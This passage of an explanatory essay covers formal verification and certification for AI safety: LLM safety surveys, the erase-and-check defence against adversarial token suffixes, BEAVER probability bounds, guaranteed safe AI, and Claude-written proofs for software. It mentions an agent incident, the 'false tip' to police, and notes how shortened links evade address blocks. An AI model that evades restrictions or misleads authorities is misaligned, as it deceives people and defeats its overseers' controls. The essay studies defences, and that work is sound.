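Here h is everything the model has seen and done so far. A verifier cannot check this statement, although it looks checkable, because nobody can write a program that correctly decides, for every history, whether an action "gets around a restriction". That would require working out what the restriction is for and whether the person who set it would object. Even a verifier that could handle a network of any size would therefore have nothing definite to prove. Pedestrians are also hard to define, but a label and a small distance provide a substitute that is useful for at least some pictures, whereas no substitute of similar quality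 exists for actions.

Engineers can write narrower rules. A browser normally uses a GET request to fetch a page and a POST request to send a form. A rule that allows only GET requests would have stopped many form submissions, and a small program between the model and the internet could enforce it without any proof about the neural network. But the rule would also block many harmless forms, and some websites accept form data through GET. Rules about addresses have similar gaps. If a tool blocks certain addresses but doesn't check where links redirect, a shortened link can still take the model to a blocked page.

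Companies therefore use human judgement, or other models trained to imitate it, to assess individual cases. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) sums up a safety evaluation as the question "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" This method is close to the survey's human oracle, but is applied to actions instead of labels. It can reveal failures that no formal property describes, but it has the limits of testing. Anthropic accepts that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it.

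### From classifiers to language models

Xiaowei Huang and Wenjie Ruan, who co-wrote the main survey, later applied its approach to chatbots in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023), written with many new co-authors and citing more than 370 references. The 2023 survey divides the known problems into inherent issues, attacks and unintended bugs, then considers four kinds of technique: falsification and evaluation, verification, runtime monitoring, and regulation and ethical use.

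The earlier survey listed monitoring as a future challenge, but the later one includes it among the main techniques and adds regulation. Explanation, which was half of the earlier survey's formula for trustworthiness, is no longer one of the four main techniques. The later survey also covers a much wider range of harms, including biased answers and leaks of private data.

The survey describes verification and validation as ways to check the "alignment" of an implementation with its specification. Alignment researchers usually mean agreement with what people intend, which also depends on whether the specification is right. A model that followed its instructions exactly could have submitted the false tip and still been aligned in the survey's sense. The 2023 survey concludes that researchers have worked intensively to identify problems, but that "rigorous yet practical methods are called for"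 to make language models meet the requirements.

Huang's later textbook *Machine Learning Safety* (2023), written with Gaojie Jin and Ruan, also has a longer list of properties: accuracy on new data, uncertainty, data poisoning, hidden backdoors, theft of a model, and attacks that reveal its training data. Most of the additions concern security. They fill a gap, because an authority has good reason to ask whether someone tampered with a network before it reached the manufacturer. But an honest developer can still choose a bad objective, and checking these properties wouldn't reveal that.

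### What people have proved about language models

Proofs that work from a language model's weights still cover only small networks. In 2020, Zhouxing Shi and others proved, for transformers with up to three layers, that a sentence would keep its label, such as "positive review", when the numbers representing one or two of its words changed slightly. The compact proofs described earlier cover transformers with only a few thousand weights. The safeNLP proofs from VNN-COMP do not cover the language model itself.

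Most guarantees for large models don't rely on analysing the weights. Aounon Kumar and others take this approach to misuse in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023). Attackers can sometimes get past a safety filter by adding a string of strange tokens to a harmful request. The paper's method, erase-and-check, removes tokens from the end one at a time, runs the filter on each shortened version, and rejects the request if the filter rejects any version.

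The proof is short. If the filter rejects a harmful request when it appears alone, and an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end, then one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the method must reject the altered prompt. This holds for any filter, and the researchers used one based on Llama 2, whose smallest version has 7 billion weights.

However, the guarantee doesn't apply if the attacker rewords the request, or if the filter would have accepted the original. Harmless requests are also more likely to be rejected, because the filter now has 21 chances to reject each one. If the added tokens can be anywhere in the text, the number of versions to check grows quickly. Removing up to three tokens from a 40-token text gives 10,701 versions, including the full text.

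BEAVER (2025), a verifier by Tarun Suresh and others, computes bounds on the probability that a model's answer to one prompt meets a rule. It does this using the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token. It works only for rules that, once broken, stay broken whatever text follows.

Suppose that a user asks for a command to run on a computer, and the rule is that the answer must not contain "rm", which deletes files. The model starts with "ls" 70% of the time, "cat" 20%, "rm" 4% and something else 6%. At least 4% of answers break the rule, so at most 96% can meet it. If the model stops straight after "ls" nine times in ten, another 63% of all answers are complete and safe. If it follows "cat" with one particular harmless file name and stops eight times in ten, that adds 16%. So the probability of meeting the rule is

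at least 63% + 16% = 79%, and at most 96%

BEAVER narrows the range by extending the unfinished answers. Unlike an estimate from random samples, the bounds are certain, as long as the probabilities are the ones the product really uses. Suresh and others applied the method to models with billions of weights, on tasks that included checking for leaks of private data and insecure code. Each result covers only one prompt. The bounds are useful when a few answers have most of the probability, but a long essay has so many possible wordings that the range might stay wide even after a lot of computation.

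Statistical certificates can cover many prompts. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (2025), Isha Chaudhary and others draw random prompts from a stated distribution, change only the demographic group each prompt mentions, and check whether the answers show bias. If 50 independent samples all pass, one can say with 95% confidence that at least 94% of such samples would pass. As with the tests of a pedestrian detector, the figure applies only to that distribution of prompts, and it depends on a reliable method for detecting bias.

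| Work | Size of the model | What the guarantee covers | Uses the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and others | Up to three layers | The label of one sentence | Yes |
| Compact proofs | A few thousand weights | Accuracy at picking the largest number | Yes |
| safeNLP problems, 2026 | 128 hidden units | Labels near one sentence's 30 numbers | Yes, but not the language model's |
| Erase-and-check | 7 billion weights or more | Rejection of a known request with added tokens | No |
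| BEAVER | Billions of weights | The chance of breaking a rule on one prompt | No, only output probabilities |

None of these guarantees applies to an agent carrying out a long task on websites it has never seen. BEAVER could in principle bound the chance that an agent's next command breaks a simple rule. But the agent receives a new page after each step, so a proof about the whole task would have to cover every page it might receive.

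### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a more ambitious use of verification. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex. The paper argues that AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical as today's critical infrastructure and should meet standards at least as strict. It would make developers responsible for demonstrating that systems above certain levels of risk or capability are safe.

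The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In a simple form, the result would be

probability, in the world model, that every effect is acceptable ≥ 1 − ε

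where ε is a very small number.

This addresses an important weakness of the four properties by covering effects as well as outputs. For a car, the specification could forbid hitting anyone, instead of requiring a label to stay the same. For the false tip, it could forbid misleading the police. But someone would then have to write a world model that includes police officers, tip forms and what people believe when they read a message.

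Andrew Dickson's main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is that a proof is about symbols, and can give strong guarantees about the physical world only if the model is accurate and someone can measure the starting conditions well enough. Engineers can do both for some machines over short periods. Dickson thinks this is close to impossible for the threats that worry people most, which involve biology and human society.

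A short calculation shows how much depends on the world model. Suppose that its probability for any event may be wrong by up to δ. Then the proof guarantees only that

true probability that every effect is acceptable ≥ 1 − ε − δ

If ε is one in a billion and δ is one in a thousand, the system may still cause an unacceptable effect about one time in a thousand. A better verifier can reduce only ε. Proofs based on an operational profile have the same problem, although a profile only has to describe which inputs arrive. A world model also has to predict what the system's actions will cause.

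Supporters can partly answer this by noting that a world model can be conservative, allowing for many possible outcomes, and that a monitor can switch to a safe backup when events don't match the model's predictions, much as in the Simplex architecture. David Dalrymple, the proposal's first-named author, designed Safeguarded AI, a programme that the British research agency ARIA launched with £59 million and that set out to build "gatekeepers" of this kind. The approach is most plausible for tasks such as balancing an electricity grid, where engineers already have good models and can say which states are dangerous. It is much less plausible for a general assistant that reads email and browses the web.

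### Proofs that a network writes

Critics also used to object, with good reason, that proofs on this scale would take far too much expert work. Language models have largely removed that objection for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), written with the company Theorem, reports that Claude wrote formal security proofs for 123 open-source libraries, working from the compiled programs. Some of the bugs it found in the process had gone unnoticed for years.

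Claude wrote these proofs about programs that people had written, not about a neural network. A separate proof checker confirmed each step, so people can accept the proofs without trusting Claude or knowing how it works. Two of the researchers, Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, had also worked on the compact proofs, which in 2024 established facts about tiny transformers. Two years later, they helped Claude, a vastly larger model, to prove facts about widely used software. Proving such facts about Claude's own behaviour was still far beyond what anyone could do.

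The libraries already had "fuzz tests", which feed a program large numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers turned these tests into specifications and had Claude prove that no input could cause a crash. This gave them a precise requirement without having to define what the software was for. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits. The proofs cover 239 starting points in the libraries, inputs below 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one kind of processor and operating system. A library could meet the specification and still return wrong results. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to the Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Proofs of this length are practical only because a program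 checks them.

As proofs become easier to produce, writing specifications becomes the main constraint. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that the bottleneck has moved to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with this work, so it has a commercial interest in the claim. But the false tip supports the same conclusion, because the specification lacked the rule about forms, and more proofs would not have added it.

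Verified software could still make agents safer by limiting what they can do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists formal verification as one kind of evidence in an assurance case, suited to showing that specified safety or containment properties hold. The proofs must be sound, and the verified model must match the system as built. A program that controls an agent's access to the internet is small and has a written purpose, so it is much better suited to such a proof than the agent itself.

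A ban on internet access is the strictest policy and also the easiest to specify, since engineers can state it exactly and check it without understanding the model. After the false tip and the other incidents, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. But an agent that books flights or answers email needs a connection, so its developers have to decide which requests to allow. A gate verified to enforce their list would also enforce any mistakes in it.
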